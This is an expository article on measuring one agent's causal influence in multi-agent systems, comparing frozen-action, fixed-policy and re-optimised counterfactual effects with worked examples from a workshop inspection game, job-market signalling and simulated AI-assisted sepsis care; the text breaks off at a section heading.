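# Measuring one agent's influence with other agents' behaviour held fixed or allowed to adapt

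## What can be held fixed when one agent's influence is measured

The usual way to measure one agent's influence on a joint outcome is to ask how the outcome would have differed had that agent acted otherwise. If a firm cuts its price and a rival leaves the market, the firm's influence is the difference between that outcome and what would have happened at the old price. Statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have worked out in some detail how to build this imagined case for physical systems. It is harder to build when other agents are involved, because they respond. At the old price, the rival might have stayed, expanded, or cut its own price first.

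Smithline (2025), in *Causality and Game Theory*, argues that "hold everything else fixed" rarely describes the relevant counterfactual in a game, because the other agents may have reason to adjust. The phrase is also ambiguous, since "everything else" could cover the other agents' actions, the rules by which they choose actions, the way they learn, or only their goals. A question about an agent's influence is not definite until the analyst specifies which of these is held fixed.

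### A worker and an inspector

For example, a workshop might have two agents. Worker A makes parts and can work carefully, which leaves 10% of them defective, or fast, which leaves 50% defective. Inspector B decides for each part whether to inspect it before it ships. B cannot see how fast A works, only whether the part carries a mark, which appears on 80% of defective parts and 20% of good ones. An inspection costs B 0.15 and repairs any defect. A defective part that ships costs B 1.

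B expects A to be careful. Out of 1,000 parts from a careful A, 100 are defective and 900 are good. The mark appears on 80 of the defective parts and 180 of the good ones, so the chance of a defect is 80/260 (about 31%) for a marked part and 20/740 (under 3%) for an unmarked one. Inspection is worthwhile when that chance exceeds 15%, so B inspects only the marked parts. The 20 unmarked defective parts, 2% of all parts, are shipped.

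Then A switches to fast. The effect on that 2% rate depends so much on what B does in the imagined case that the rate may climb steeply or fall.

### Actions, policies and the model around them

An action is what an agent does at one moment, such as B inspecting a particular part. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, such as B's rule of inspecting a part only if it carries a mark. A policy may involve chance, as when an inspector checks marked parts nine times in ten. A co-player is any agent other than the one whose influence the analyst wants to measure, so here B is the co-player.

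A common model for agents who act repeatedly is the multi-agent Markov decision process, which Boutilier set out in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996). At each step, every agent picks an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the agents' combined actions. A run of the process produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the one that occurred is the factual trajectory.

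In the basic version, every agent's policy takes the whole state as input. The workshop differs because B sees the mark but not A's speed. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) represents such cases with diagrams in which arrows run from whatever an agent observes to its decision. A missing arrow means the agent decides without that information.

Transition probabilities are enough for forecasting. They are not enough for replaying one particular case with a change, and for that the analyst needs a structural causal model: equations that compute each variable from its causes and a noise term. For a single part in the workshop, let u and v be two independent random numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then:

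- the part is defective if u is below 0.10 (A careful) or below 0.50 (A fast);
- it carries the mark if v is below 0.80 (defective part) or below 0.20 (good part);
- B inspects it if it carries the mark;
- it ships defective if it is defective and B does not inspect it.

All the randomness comes from u and v, and their values determine everything else. The third line is B's policy, which has the same status in the model as the equations for the physics of the workshop.

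### Making a change and replaying the case

To change a variable in such a model, the analyst replaces its equation with a chosen value and leaves every other equation alone. This is the do-operation, written do(X = x). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill. Normally the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter. Setting the flame to low by other means, such as kerosene and a match, overrides that dependence. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas knob stays where it was, because changes travel only from causes to effects.

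Setting a variable is different from observing it. In a job-market example that Hammond and colleagues use, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and can go to university before applying to a firm. The firm's automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not temperament. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. Suppose that only hard workers go, and that the system hires every graduate. Someone who observes that the worker is a graduate can infer that the worker is hard-working and gets a payoff of 5 − 1 = 4. If an outsider forces the worker to go, the worker is still equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, so the expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5.

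A counterfactual combines the two by using what the analyst observed in the actual case to work out what a change would have done in that same case. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives the procedure in three steps. The analyst first infers the noise from what happened, which Pearl calls abduction, then makes the change by the do-operation, and finally recomputes everything downstream with the inferred noise and the altered equations.

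Suppose A, working carefully, has made a good part with no mark, and we want to know whether it would have been defective had A worked fast. Because the part is good, u must be at least 0.10, and all values from 0.10 to 1 are equally likely. Because it has no mark, v must be at least 0.20. If A had worked fast, the part would have been defective if u were below 0.50. The values from 0.10 to 0.50 cover 0.40 of the 0.90 range, so the probability is 4/9, or about 44%. For a new part made fast, it would be 50%. The probability is lower for this part because its good outcome rules out values of u below 0.10.

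The 44% depends on an assumption in the equations above, that a fast A would spoil every part a careful A would spoil. The defect rates cannot confirm this. If A used different tools at the two speeds and the flaws arose independently, the defect rates would still be 10% and 50%, but the answer for this part would be 50%. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, face the same problem in multi-agent decision processes, where several structural models can match the same observed behaviour but disagree about counterfactuals. They resolve it by assuming independent noise terms and a condition they call noise monotonicity. Any such decision process and set of policies can satisfy this condition, so it does not limit what behaviour the model can describe, only what the model implies about cases that did not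 occur.

### Best responses and equilibrium

The methods so far treat B's policy as one more equation, without explaining why B has it. Game theory can explain it as a best response, which is a policy that gives an agent its highest expected payoff against the others' policies. If A is careful, inspecting only marked parts costs B an average of 0.059 per part, with 0.039 for inspections and 0.02 for undetected defects. Inspecting nothing would cost 0.10 and inspecting everything 0.15. B's policy is therefore a best response to a careful A, and B could have a reason to drop it if A were no longer careful.

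A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others. Smithline gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players each lose 1 if both cooperate and 1.9 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses 0.5 and the other player loses 7. Each player loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated.

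Even this definition requires deciding what to hold fixed. To check for an equilibrium, one changes a single agent's policy, keeps all the other policies as they are, and sees whether that agent gains. This question does not yet arise in the workshop example, because A has no payoffs there. B responds to what B expects of A, but the example does not specify whether A would want to work carefully.

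### Four assumptions about the co-players

An analyst who asks about A's switch can let B respond in four ways, and each defines a different effect.

| Effect | What the co-player keeps | What B does once A is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-action effect | Its actions | Inspects exactly the parts B would have inspected had A stayed careful |
| Fixed-policy effect | Its policy | Inspects whichever parts now carry the mark |
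| Learning-path effect | Its learning rule | Starts by inspecting marked parts and revises the policy as experience accumulates |
| Re-optimised effect | Its payoffs | Chooses the policy that is cheapest against a fast A |

People most often confuse the first two. An agent's actions can change even when its policy is held fixed. In the earlier example, the good, unmarked part might have been defective if A had worked fast. A defective part might also have carried the mark, and B, following the same rule, would then have inspected it instead of leaving it uninspected.

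*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters for accountability. An AI system suggests a treatment for a patient with sepsis, and a clinician who sees both the patient and the suggestion either accepts it or overrides it. Suppose the AI suggested treatment C and the patient did badly. An analysis that holds the clinician's policy fixed might clearly show that the patient would have done better if the AI had suggested treatment E. Yet E itself might be no better for the patient than C, because the suggestion of E could have prompted the clinician to override it with a different treatment. The fixed-policy effect counts that improvement in full, so it correctly describes what would have happened but is a poor guide to whether the AI's suggestion was sound.

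Freezing the clinician's actions instead would remove the influence that passes through the clinician's behaviour. In their paper on effect decomposition, Triantafyllou and colleagues define such a measure, the state-specific effect, in which every later action, including the acting agent's own, takes its value from the factual trajectory. This leaves only the influence that travels through the environment. However, the frozen actions can together form behaviour that no policy would produce. In the workshop, a frozen B lets a part go by with the mark in plain view, because B's action is copied from the actual case, where the mark was absent.

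The two effects agree when the change alters nothing that the co-players respond to. For example, a clinician who decides whether to override the AI by looking only at the patient's condition, and not at the AI's suggestion, will make the same first decision under C as under E. Once a different treatment has changed the patient's condition, the clinician may decide differently, and the two effects can differ. Over many steps the difference may be large. In one simulated case from the paper on decomposition, the treatment failed, but it would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82% if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. That estimate includes the effects of all later choices by the clinician and the AI, made under unchanged policies but for a patient in a different condition.

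The third assumption, learning, requires more detail. The analyst has to state B's starting policy, a rule by which experience changes it, and the period over which to measure the effect. Hammond and colleagues contrast their own models, which specify only that agents choose rationally, with an earlier formalism called settable systems, which specifies the procedures agents use to select actions and can represent learning. B could learn from what changes once A is fast, since half of all parts then carry the mark instead of 26%, and far more inspections find a defect. The learning rule determines how quickly B draws a conclusion from this and whether the conclusion is right, so the effect after fifty parts may be very different from the effect after fifty thousand.

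Under re-optimisation, B knows that A is fast and picks a best response, and the analyst does not model the steps by which B adapts. With one co-player, this takes a single optimisation. When several agents re-optimise and each one's best policy depends on the others', the analyst has to look for an equilibrium, and there may be more than one.

### Changing one action and changing a policy

The do-operation can replace a single action or an entire policy, and the co-players' response may depend on which. Hammond and colleagues build their framework around this point. They distinguish post-policy interventions, which are made after agents choose their policies and so leave them no chance to adjust, from pre-policy interventions, which agents know about before they choose. The two differ in what agents know when they choose their policies, not in the order of play. Whether one randomises an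 agent's action or installs a policy that randomises can matter a great deal when there are co-players, though it hardly matters with a single agent.

In one equilibrium of Hammond and colleagues' job market example, lazy workers stay away from university and half of the hard workers go, while the hiring system hires every graduate and four out of five non-graduates. The worker's expected payoff is 4. Suppose a lottery instead sends the worker to university with probability one half. If the hiring system has already settled on its policy, the worker's expected payoff is 3.75, the average of 3.5 with university and 4 without. If the firm knows of the lottery before the system settles on a policy, a degree no longer indicates anything about temperament. Hiring still benefits the firm on average, because it gains 3 from a hard worker and loses 2 on a lazy one, so the system hires everybody and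 the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. Hammond and colleagues report the 4.25; the 3.75 follows from the same payoffs. The same lottery therefore lowers the worker's expected payoff by 0.25 if the hiring system's policy is already fixed and raises it by 0.25 if the system can take the lottery into account.

In the workshop, A might hurry a single part, which changes one action. B would have no reason to rethink the inspection policy over one part among thousands, so only the frozen-action and fixed-policy effects are of much interest. A's switch to fast is a change of policy that applies to every part from then on, so any of the four assumptions could hold. Since B cannot see A's speed, B will re-optimise only if somebody tells B about the switch or B works it out from the parts.

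## Computing the effect with co-players' actions or policies fixed

The frozen-action effect and the fixed-policy effect are both computed by replaying a case in the structural causal model with the same change to A's action and the same noise. Any difference between the results comes from how the analyst fills in B's action.

### Formulas and procedure

Let a be the action that the agent took and a′ the alternative. Let L(a) be the later actions that all the agents took after a, and L(a′) the later actions that they would have taken after a′ under unchanged policies. Finally, let Y(x, L) be the expected outcome if the environment responds to action x and the later actions are L, averaged over all the noise values that fit the factual trajectory. Then:

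- frozen-action effect = Y(a′, L(a)) − Y(a, L(a))
- fixed-policy effect = Y(a′, L(a′)) − Y(a, L(a))

Both lines subtract what actually happened. The first quantity is the state-specific effect from the previous section, and Triantafyllou and colleagues call the second the total counterfactual effect.

To compute either effect, the analyst follows Pearl's three steps. Inferring the noise takes one line of arithmetic for a single part in the workshop, but it is rarely that easy over many steps. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore draw noise values at random from those that fit the trajectory, replay the case with each draw and average the results. They used 100 draws per effect. In each replay, the analyst sets the action in question to a′. For the fixed-policy effect, the analyst then recomputes every later state and action in order, each from its own equation. For the frozen-action effect,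 the analyst copies the later actions from the factual trajectory and recomputes only the states.

In the previous section's example, B did not inspect a good, unmarked part that would have been defective with probability 4/9 had A been fast. With B's action frozen, B still does not inspect the part, whatever it looks like, so it ships defective with probability 4/9. The actual part was good, so the frozen-action effect is +4/9.

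With B's policy fixed, a defective part ships only if it still has no mark, which requires v to be at least 0.80. The probability that v is at least 0.80, given that it is at least 0.20, is 0.20/0.80, or 1/4. The fixed-policy effect is therefore 4/9 × 1/4 = 1/9.

The same calculation works for the average over all parts. A careful A ships 2% defective. If A is fast and B keeps the policy, half of all parts are defective and a fifth of those have no mark, so 10% ship defective and the fixed-policy effect is +0.08. The frozen-action figure takes one more step, because B now inspects the parts that would have carried a mark had A been careful:

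- 10% of parts are defective at either speed. B inspects four fifths of them, and 2% of all parts ship defective from this group.
- 40% of parts are defective only if A is fast. A careful A would have made them well, and four fifths of them would have had no mark. B lets those through, which adds 32%.

The total is 34%, and the frozen-action effect is +0.32, four times the fixed-policy effect.

The frozen-action effect of +0.32 still includes the influence of B's inspections, because a frozen B inspects 26% of the parts. It leaves out only B's response to A's switch. If B inspected nothing, the switch would raise the rate of shipped defects from 10% to 50%, an effect of +0.40.

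Recent methods for analysing teams of artificial agents hold either co-players' actions or their policies fixed. *MAGIC* (2026) replaces one agent's current action, keeps its teammates' simultaneous actions, and uses a learned model to predict how much the teammates' future states would differ. *MACIE* (2025) replaces an agent's whole sequence of actions with one drawn from a baseline policy, and uses a learned causal model to simulate how everyone else responds. This is a fixed-policy calculation because the model that generates the other agents' actions stays the same, although the paper describes those agents as able to "adapt". Neither calculation would apply if the other agents could learn of the change in advance and choose new policies.

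### Effects that run through other agents

Some agents affect the outcome only through other agents, so their frozen-action effect is always zero. Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example in a small grid world, where a language model acts as planner and tells two simulated actors which objects to pick up and where to take them. In the factual run, both actors carried pink objects to the pink delivery point. In the counterfactual, the planner tells the second actor to pick up a green object instead. This changes the total reward if the actors can respond, but not if their actions are frozen, because the planner never acts on the environment directly.

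To measure this kind of influence, Triantafyllou and colleagues define the agent-specific effect. When the analyst is interested in the influence that runs through all the agents together, the formula is:

- agent-specific effect = Y(a, L(a′)) − Y(a, L(a))

The environment responds to the action the agent actually took, but every agent then acts as it would have under the alternative. To measure the influence through only some agents, the analyst takes those agents' later actions from L(a′) and the other agents' later actions from L(a).

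In the workshop, the agent-specific effect of A's switch on shipped defects is zero. B would inspect more parts if A were fast, but the additional inspections fall on parts that a careful A made well, so they prevent no defects from shipping. If the outcome is instead the number of inspections, the agent-specific and fixed-policy effects are both +0.24, because B inspects 50% of parts if A is fast and 26% if A is careful. The frozen-action effect on inspections is zero by construction.

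With more than one agent acting later, the analyst has to keep track of which actions come from which case. Suppose an AI suggested treatment C to a clinician, and we want the effect of suggesting E that runs through the clinician. The calculation needs three cases:

1. the factual one, in which the AI suggested C;
2. an imagined case in which the AI suggests E and both the AI and the clinician carry on under their usual policies;
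3. a combined case, in which the AI's suggestions, including the first, are the factual ones, and the clinician acts as in the case with E.

The effect is the difference in outcome between the combined case and the factual one.

A path-specific effect, an older and seemingly simpler tool, would miss part of the influence because it would fix the AI's later suggestions. It measures how much of an effect travels along chosen arrows of a causal diagram. The analyst would let the clinician see E, block the arrow from the AI's suggestion to the patient, and set the AI's later suggestions to the ones it really made. But after E the AI would have made different ones, so the clinician in the calculation would be responding to advice that the AI would not have given.

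Blocking the arrow to the patient causes a second problem. Suppose a clinician ignores the AI's suggestions and takes over whenever the patient is in critical condition. The clinician does not react to seeing E, and the blocked arrow prevents E from changing the patient's condition. The path-specific effect is therefore always zero, even though E might have changed the patient's condition and led the clinician to take over at the next step. Unblocking the arrow fixes this but creates the opposite error, because the effect can then be positive for a clinician who never overrides the AI. The agent-specific effect avoids both errors because it takes the clinician's actions from a complete replay with E, in which the AI and the patient respond as they normally would.

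### How much ran through the clinician in simulated sepsis care

Triantafyllou and colleagues tried the measure in a simulator of sepsis treatment. Each simulated patient has four vital signs and a 20% chance of having diabetes. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The clinician, who is also a computed policy, either accepts this or substitutes another treatment. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or recovers enough to leave earlier.

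The researchers computed the AI's policy from slightly wrong probabilities to give the clinician a reason to disagree. In these probabilities, antibiotics work better and vasopressors work worse than in the simulator, so the AI recommends vasopressors too rarely. A trust parameter, μ, sets how readily the clinician accepts the AI's recommendations.

For each level of trust, the researchers generated 100 runs in which treatment failed, and computed the fixed-policy effect of every alternative action either agent could have taken. They kept the 9,197 alternatives that would have turned failure into success with an estimated probability of at least 0.8, and computed how much of each one's effect ran through the other agent.

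Even at μ = 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's alternatives had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In those cases, the clinician's changed behaviour would probably have saved the patient even if the AI had kept its original recommendations. The 40% is a share of alternatives that the researchers selected for very large effects in failed runs, so it does not measure how often an AI's recommendations work through the clinician in general.

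The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician always accepted the AI's choice, as it should. The path-specific effect did worse, because it could be positive even for a clinician who followed the AI blindly. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the agent-specific effect could help an analyst understand how far a clinician trusts an AI. That seems optimistic, because the calculation takes the clinician's policy as an input, which already includes how often the clinician overrides the AI. The measure is more useful for working out how a given level of trust affects patients.

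### Why the parts need not add up

In the workshop, the fixed-policy effect is 0.08, well below the sum of the frozen-action effect (0.32), which travels through the environment, and the agent-specific effect (0), which travels through the agents. The table shows why by listing the share of parts that ship defective under all four combinations.

| | B inspects as if A were careful | B inspects as if A were fast |
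|---|---|---|
| A makes the parts carefully | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| A makes the parts fast | 0.34 | 0.10 |

When A works fast, B inspects an additional 24% of parts, all of which A spoils only by working fast. The additional inspections achieve nothing when A makes these parts carefully, as the top row shows, but each one catches a defect when A makes them fast, so the bottom row falls from 0.34 to 0.10. Neither effect includes the benefit of inspecting spoiled parts, because the frozen-action effect leaves out the additional inspections and the agent-specific effect leaves out the spoiled parts.

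Triantafyllou and colleagues prove a decomposition that does add up. It uses what they call the reverse state-specific effect, which starts from the imagined case with a′ and all the responses to it, and then puts the original action back while keeping those responses:

- reverse state-specific effect = Y(a, L(a′)) − Y(a′, L(a′))
- fixed-policy effect = agent-specific effect through all agents − reverse state-specific effect

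The theorem holds because the term Y(a, L(a′)) appears in both quantities on the right and cancels, leaving Y(a′, L(a′)) − Y(a, L(a)). In the workshop, the reverse state-specific effect is 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.08, and the fixed-policy effect is 0 − (−0.08) = 0.08. Pearl proved in 2001 that an effect can be split into direct and indirect parts, and the theorem extends this result to sequences of decisions.

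They apply it to the override in the failed sepsis treatment from the previous section. The effect through the agents is about 0.374 and the reverse state-specific effect is about −0.446. Subtracting the second from the first gives the total effect of 0.82. On this account, 45.6% of the effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% from what the override would have done to the patient's condition. The AI accounts for more of the agents' share than the clinician does.

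These percentages depend, however, on which corner of the table the calculation starts from. It can also start from the other corner, with the frozen-action effect, and then add the responses. In the workshop this gives 0.08 = 0.32 − 0.24. Both equations are correct, but B's response contributes nothing in the first and prevents three quarters of the damage in the second. An analyst who reports a share "due to the agents" should say which equation it comes from. The second seems more natural for asking how much good B's vigilance did, because it measures the effect of the additional inspections on the parts that B would really have faced.

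The paper's grid world shows that the partial effects can have the opposite sign from the total. An actor loses an average of 50 points for crossing a pink cell, or 15 if it is carrying a pink object. For green cells, the average loss is 40 points, or 10 with a green object. In the factual run the total reward was 183.2. When the researchers made the second actor pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner sent it through the green cells to the green delivery point, and in one sampled replay the reward rose to 199.0. If the later actions were held fixed, the actor would carry the green object through the pink cells. It would carry the pink object through the green cells if it kept that object but took the new route. Either mismatch brings the full penalties, so both partial effects are negative.

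The effects through each agent alone also may not sum to the effect through all of them together. In a second sepsis experiment with 8,728 alternatives, the sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from their joint effect by up to 95%. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, an averaging rule from game theory, to divide the joint effect among the agents.

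The researchers trace the environment's part of the effect to particular moments by measuring how much less uncertain the reverse state-specific effect becomes when the noise at a given step is also known. In the failed treatment, nearly all the uncertainty came from the patient's condition at step 13, three steps after the override. Most of the 437 alternatives they examined this way also had one or a few decisive moments.

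### What the data cannot settle

Like the 44% in the previous section, all the figures for single cases depend on assumptions about noise, but the average fixed-policy effect does not. The workshop could estimate it by having A make one batch carefully and another fast, without telling B, and comparing the rates of shipped defects. The effect is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08.

The average frozen-action effect does not have this advantage, because it combines parts made fast with the inspections B would have carried out had A made the same parts carefully, and nobody can make the same part twice. Suppose we know only the defect rates and the marking rates, and assume that defects and marks have independent noise. The effect is then +0.32 if a fast A spoils every part that a careful A would have spoiled, +0.35 if the flaws at the two speeds are independent, and +0.38 if a fast A never spoils the parts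 that a careful A would have spoiled. For the single good, unmarked part, the frozen-action effect could be anywhere from 4/9 to 5/9, and the fixed-policy effect anywhere from 0 to about 0.14. The frozen-action effect is larger than the fixed-policy effect in all of these models.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the agent-specific effect is non-identifiable, even as an average, whenever the outcome comes more than one step after the action. This means its value can differ between models with the same causal diagram and the same observable behaviour. Experiments would not help, because the effect is defined using two versions of the patient's next condition, and no patient is ever in both at once. The clinician responds to the condition that would follow E, while the illness continues from the condition that would follow C.

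Their remedy is the noise monotonicity condition from the previous section. The analyst ranks the possible values of each variable and assumes that a higher noise value never moves the variable down its ranking, whatever values its causes take. In the workshop, a low u means a defect and a high u means a good part at either speed, so the assumption holds. Once the rankings are fixed, the analyst can compute every counterfactual probability from the observable probabilities.

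With two possible values there is nothing to choose, because turning a ranking upside down leaves the counterfactuals unchanged. With three, the choice matters. Suppose that half of all defects are scratches and half are cracks, at both speeds. The chance that a good part would have been cracked had A been fast depends on the ranking:

| Ranking | Chance of a crack | Chance of any defect |
|---|---|---|
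| good, scratched, cracked | 17% | 44% |
| scratched, good, cracked | 22% | 44% |
| good, cracked, scratched | 28% | 44% |

Nothing in the workshop's records would favour one row over another.

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much a wrong ranking distorts the estimates, using a game whose causal model they had built themselves. Six agents move through a network by going up, straight or down, and try to finish with two at each of three end points. The researchers compared estimated agent-specific effects with the correct values for 854 alternative actions. The estimates were still fairly good when the assumed policies were slightly wrong (by up to 0.05 in the probability of a random move), but assuming the wrong ranking of the three moves could produce large errors. The error was relatively low when they assumed the exact reverse of the correct ranking, as expected, because a ranking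 and its reverse imply the same counterfactuals.

The researchers did not know the sepsis simulator's true causal model, so they repeated the analysis with five other randomly chosen sets of rankings. The trends with trust were similar each time. This is good evidence for the trends, which are averages over thousands of actions, but weaker evidence for a single figure such as the 0.374 for one failed treatment, because errors in individual cases can cancel out in an average.

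An analyst who does not want to pick a ranking can compute bounds over all the causal models that fit. Without further assumptions, these bounds are often very wide, or even run from 0 to 1, and they get looser with every additional step, according to *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025). In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) narrow the bounds with two assumptions, one of which is that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the replay. They also allow for errors in probabilities estimated from data.

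In their navigation task, where the true value of a policy was 333, the bounds averaged 183 and 398 after 10,000 simulated runs, and 241 and 389 after a million. With the exact probabilities, they were still 249 and 387. More data reduces the statistical uncertainty, but most of the width that remains after a million runs comes from not knowing the causal model.

Lally and colleagues also tested the common practice of assuming one convenient model, the Gumbel-max model, which adds random noise to the log-probability of each possible next state and picks the state with the highest total. They used it to choose changes to an agent's actions, then scored those changes under the least favourable causal model that fits. In the navigation task, the changes scored 227 on average, compared with 283 for changes chosen with the bounds. In a second task, on a slippery grid, they scored −4.8, compared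 with 34.6. The comparison somewhat favours the bounds, which are designed for the worst case. All of these tasks have a single decision-maker, and Triantafyllou and colleagues mention bounds only as a possible extension of their own method.

### Influence on actions instead of outcomes

A measure that avoids most of these difficulties comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted artificial agents to learn to coordinate, and gave them an additional reward for influencing what other agents do. The influence of agent k's action on agent j is:

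- influence = KL( p(j's action | k's action, j's situation) ‖ p(j's action | j's situation) )

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The first distribution is the one j's policy gives after the action k took. The second is the average of the distributions j's policy gives for each action k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take that action. With several co-players, k's reward is the sum of its influence on each of them.

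This is a fixed-policy measure, because j's existing policy determines the response to every alternative. It concerns j's next action, whereas the effects above concern the final outcome. It also compares the probabilities of j's actions and doesn't require working out which action j would have taken in one particular replay. Jaques and colleagues can therefore skip inferring noise, since they built the agents and know and can store everything that goes into each decision, including the agent's internal memory.

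In the workshop, A's influence on B depends on what counts as B's situation. If it includes the mark, A's influence is zero, since B looks at nothing else. Jaques and colleagues also use a version in which k's action affects j's action one step later, so influence can pass through the environment. In that version, B inspects with probability 0.50 after A works fast and 0.26 after A works carefully. If A works fast half the time, B's average inspection probability is 0.38, and the influence is 0.030 for fast work and 0.032 for careful work (with natural logarithms). If A is almost always careful, the average is close to 0.26, and the influence is about 0.13 for fast work and almost zero for careful work. The score therefore depends on how unusual the action is for A, whereas the fixed-policy effect on shipped defects does not. The score is also never negative, so it cannot show whether the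 influence did good or harm.

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games where agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. In both games, agents trained with the reward collectively earned more than standard agents. In one game, an agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple and otherwise stand still. Another agent could tell from these movements when there were apples outside its own field of view, which gave the first agent influence.

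Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also gain influence in uncooperative ways. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) likewise notes that the reward ignores whether the influence benefits anyone. Jaques and colleagues expect less of a problem when influence runs through messages, because a self-interested listener can ignore unhelpful ones. Across 100 training set-ups per game, agents that were more open to influence through messages tended to earn more reward, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. This fits their explanation, but the correlations could also arise if some set-ups produced better-trained agents.

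In the first version of the method, k needs access to j's policy. In a later version, each agent instead trains its own model to predict what the others will do. Poor predictions make the influence score noisy, so an agent gets the reward only when the other agent is in view. Because all the agents keep learning during training, each score reflects a co-player's policy at that moment, and the same action may have a different influence later.

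## Computing the effect when co-players choose new policies

The frozen-action and fixed-policy calculations reuse what B did, or would have done, when it expected A to be careful. The re-optimised effect depends on a policy that B has not used yet. To find that policy, the analyst needs B's payoffs and an assumption about how B chooses among policies.

### The inspector's new policy

Suppose somebody tells B that A now works fast. Out of 1,000 parts, 500 are defective, and 400 of those and 100 of the good ones carry the mark. The chance of a defect is 400/500 (80%) for a marked part and 100/500 (20%) for an unmarked one. Inspection is worthwhile when that chance is above 15%, so B should now inspect the unmarked parts too. The table gives B's average cost per part, with the share of parts that ship defective in brackets.

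| B's policy | A is careful | A is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | 0.10 (10%) | 0.50 (50%) |
| Inspect marked parts | 0.059 (2%) | 0.175 (10%) |
| Inspect everything | 0.15 (0%) | 0.15 (0%) |

B's best response to a fast A is to inspect everything, at a cost of 0.15 instead of 0.175. Shipped defects then fall from 2% to 0, so A's careless work leaves customers slightly better off if B knows about it. The re-optimised effect is −0.02, compared with +0.08 when B's policy was fixed and +0.32 when B's actions were frozen.

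B bears the cost of the improvement. If the outcome is B's cost per part, the re-optimised effect is 0.15 − 0.059 = +0.091, compared with +0.116 under the fixed policy, so adapting reduces the harm to B but does not eliminate it.

For the single good, unmarked part from the earlier calculation, the re-optimised effect is 0. B would inspect the part whatever it looked like, so the part would ship without a defect, as it actually did. The effect was 4/9 with B's action frozen and 1/9 with B's policy fixed.

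To write this as a formula, let p be A's original policy and p′ the new one. Let b be B's best response to p, and b′ B's best response to p′. If Y(p, b) is the expected outcome when A follows p and B follows b, then:

- fixed-policy effect = Y(p′, b) − Y(p, b) = 0.10 − 0.02 = +0.08
- re-optimised effect = Y(p′, b′) − Y(p, b) = 0 − 0.02 = −0.02

The difference between the two, −0.10, is what B's change of policy achieves when A is fast.

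A slightly larger change in A's policy can make the re-optimised effect jump. B's best response stays the same until about 41% of parts are defective. If A's new way of working spoiled 40% of parts, B would still inspect only the marked ones, 8% of all parts would ship defective, and the effect would be +0.06. At 42%, B would inspect everything and the effect would be −0.02.

The re-optimised effect depends just as much on B's payoffs. If an inspection cost 0.21 instead of 0.15, inspecting an unmarked part would not be worthwhile for B even with a fast A. B would then keep the old policy, and the re-optimised effect would be +0.08. An analyst with only a rough estimate of the inspection cost may therefore get the sign of the effect wrong. This error cannot arise in the fixed-policy calculation, which does not use B's payoffs.

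### Mechanised causal games

Hammond and colleagues provide a general method for such calculations, based on what they call mechanised games. The analyst builds one in four steps:

1. Draw the causal diagram of the game, with its chance events, decisions and payoffs.
2. Give every variable one more parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable gets its value. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. The mechanism of a chance event is its probabilities, and that of a payoff is the rule for calculating it.
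3. Draw arrows into each policy from the mechanisms that the agent takes into account when choosing it.
4. For each policy, state a rationality relation, which lists the policies the agent might choose for every setting of those mechanisms.

In the workshop example, arrows run into B's policy from A's policy, the defect rates, the marking rates and B's costs. No arrows run into A's policy, because A has no payoffs.

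The third step separates games from ordinary causal models, which usually assume that mechanisms are independent, so changing how one variable gets its value doesn't change the others' mechanisms. Agents who choose their policies in response to each other violate this assumption. The arrows between policies can even form a cycle, as when each of two agents wants to match the other.

The fourth step uses a relation instead of an equation because an agent may be indifferent between several policies. If each agent makes one decision and the relation is best response, the sets of policies that satisfy every relation are the Nash equilibria. The analyst can also choose a weaker relation, such as one that lets an agent accept any policy whose expected payoff is within some margin of the best. When A is fast, B's expected loss is 0.175 under the old policy and 0.15 under the new one, so if B tolerates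 a shortfall of 0.03, both policies qualify. The model then doesn't determine whether the effect will be +0.08 or −0.02.

Post-policy and pre-policy interventions act on different layers of this diagram. A post-policy intervention sets an ordinary variable, such as an action, and a pre-policy intervention sets a mechanism. The order of the computation differs accordingly:

- **Post-policy:** solve the original game for the agents' policies, keep those policies, then make the change and compute the outcome.
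- **Pre-policy:** make the change, solve the altered game for the agents' policies, then compute the outcome.

In both cases, the effect is the difference from the outcome of the original game. Setting A's policy before B chooses also removes any arrows into A's policy, so A does not respond to B's new inspections, even if A's payoffs would give it a reason to.

A pre-policy intervention can also change something other than a policy. Suppose A stays careful but the cost of an inspection rises to 0.35. Only 31% of marked parts are defective, so B stops inspecting, and shipped defects rise from 2% to 10%. If the cost rises after B has settled on a policy, shipped defects stay at 2%. The inspection cost affects quality only through B's choice of policy, so any method that holds B's policy fixed will show no effect.

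### Forced and random university attendance

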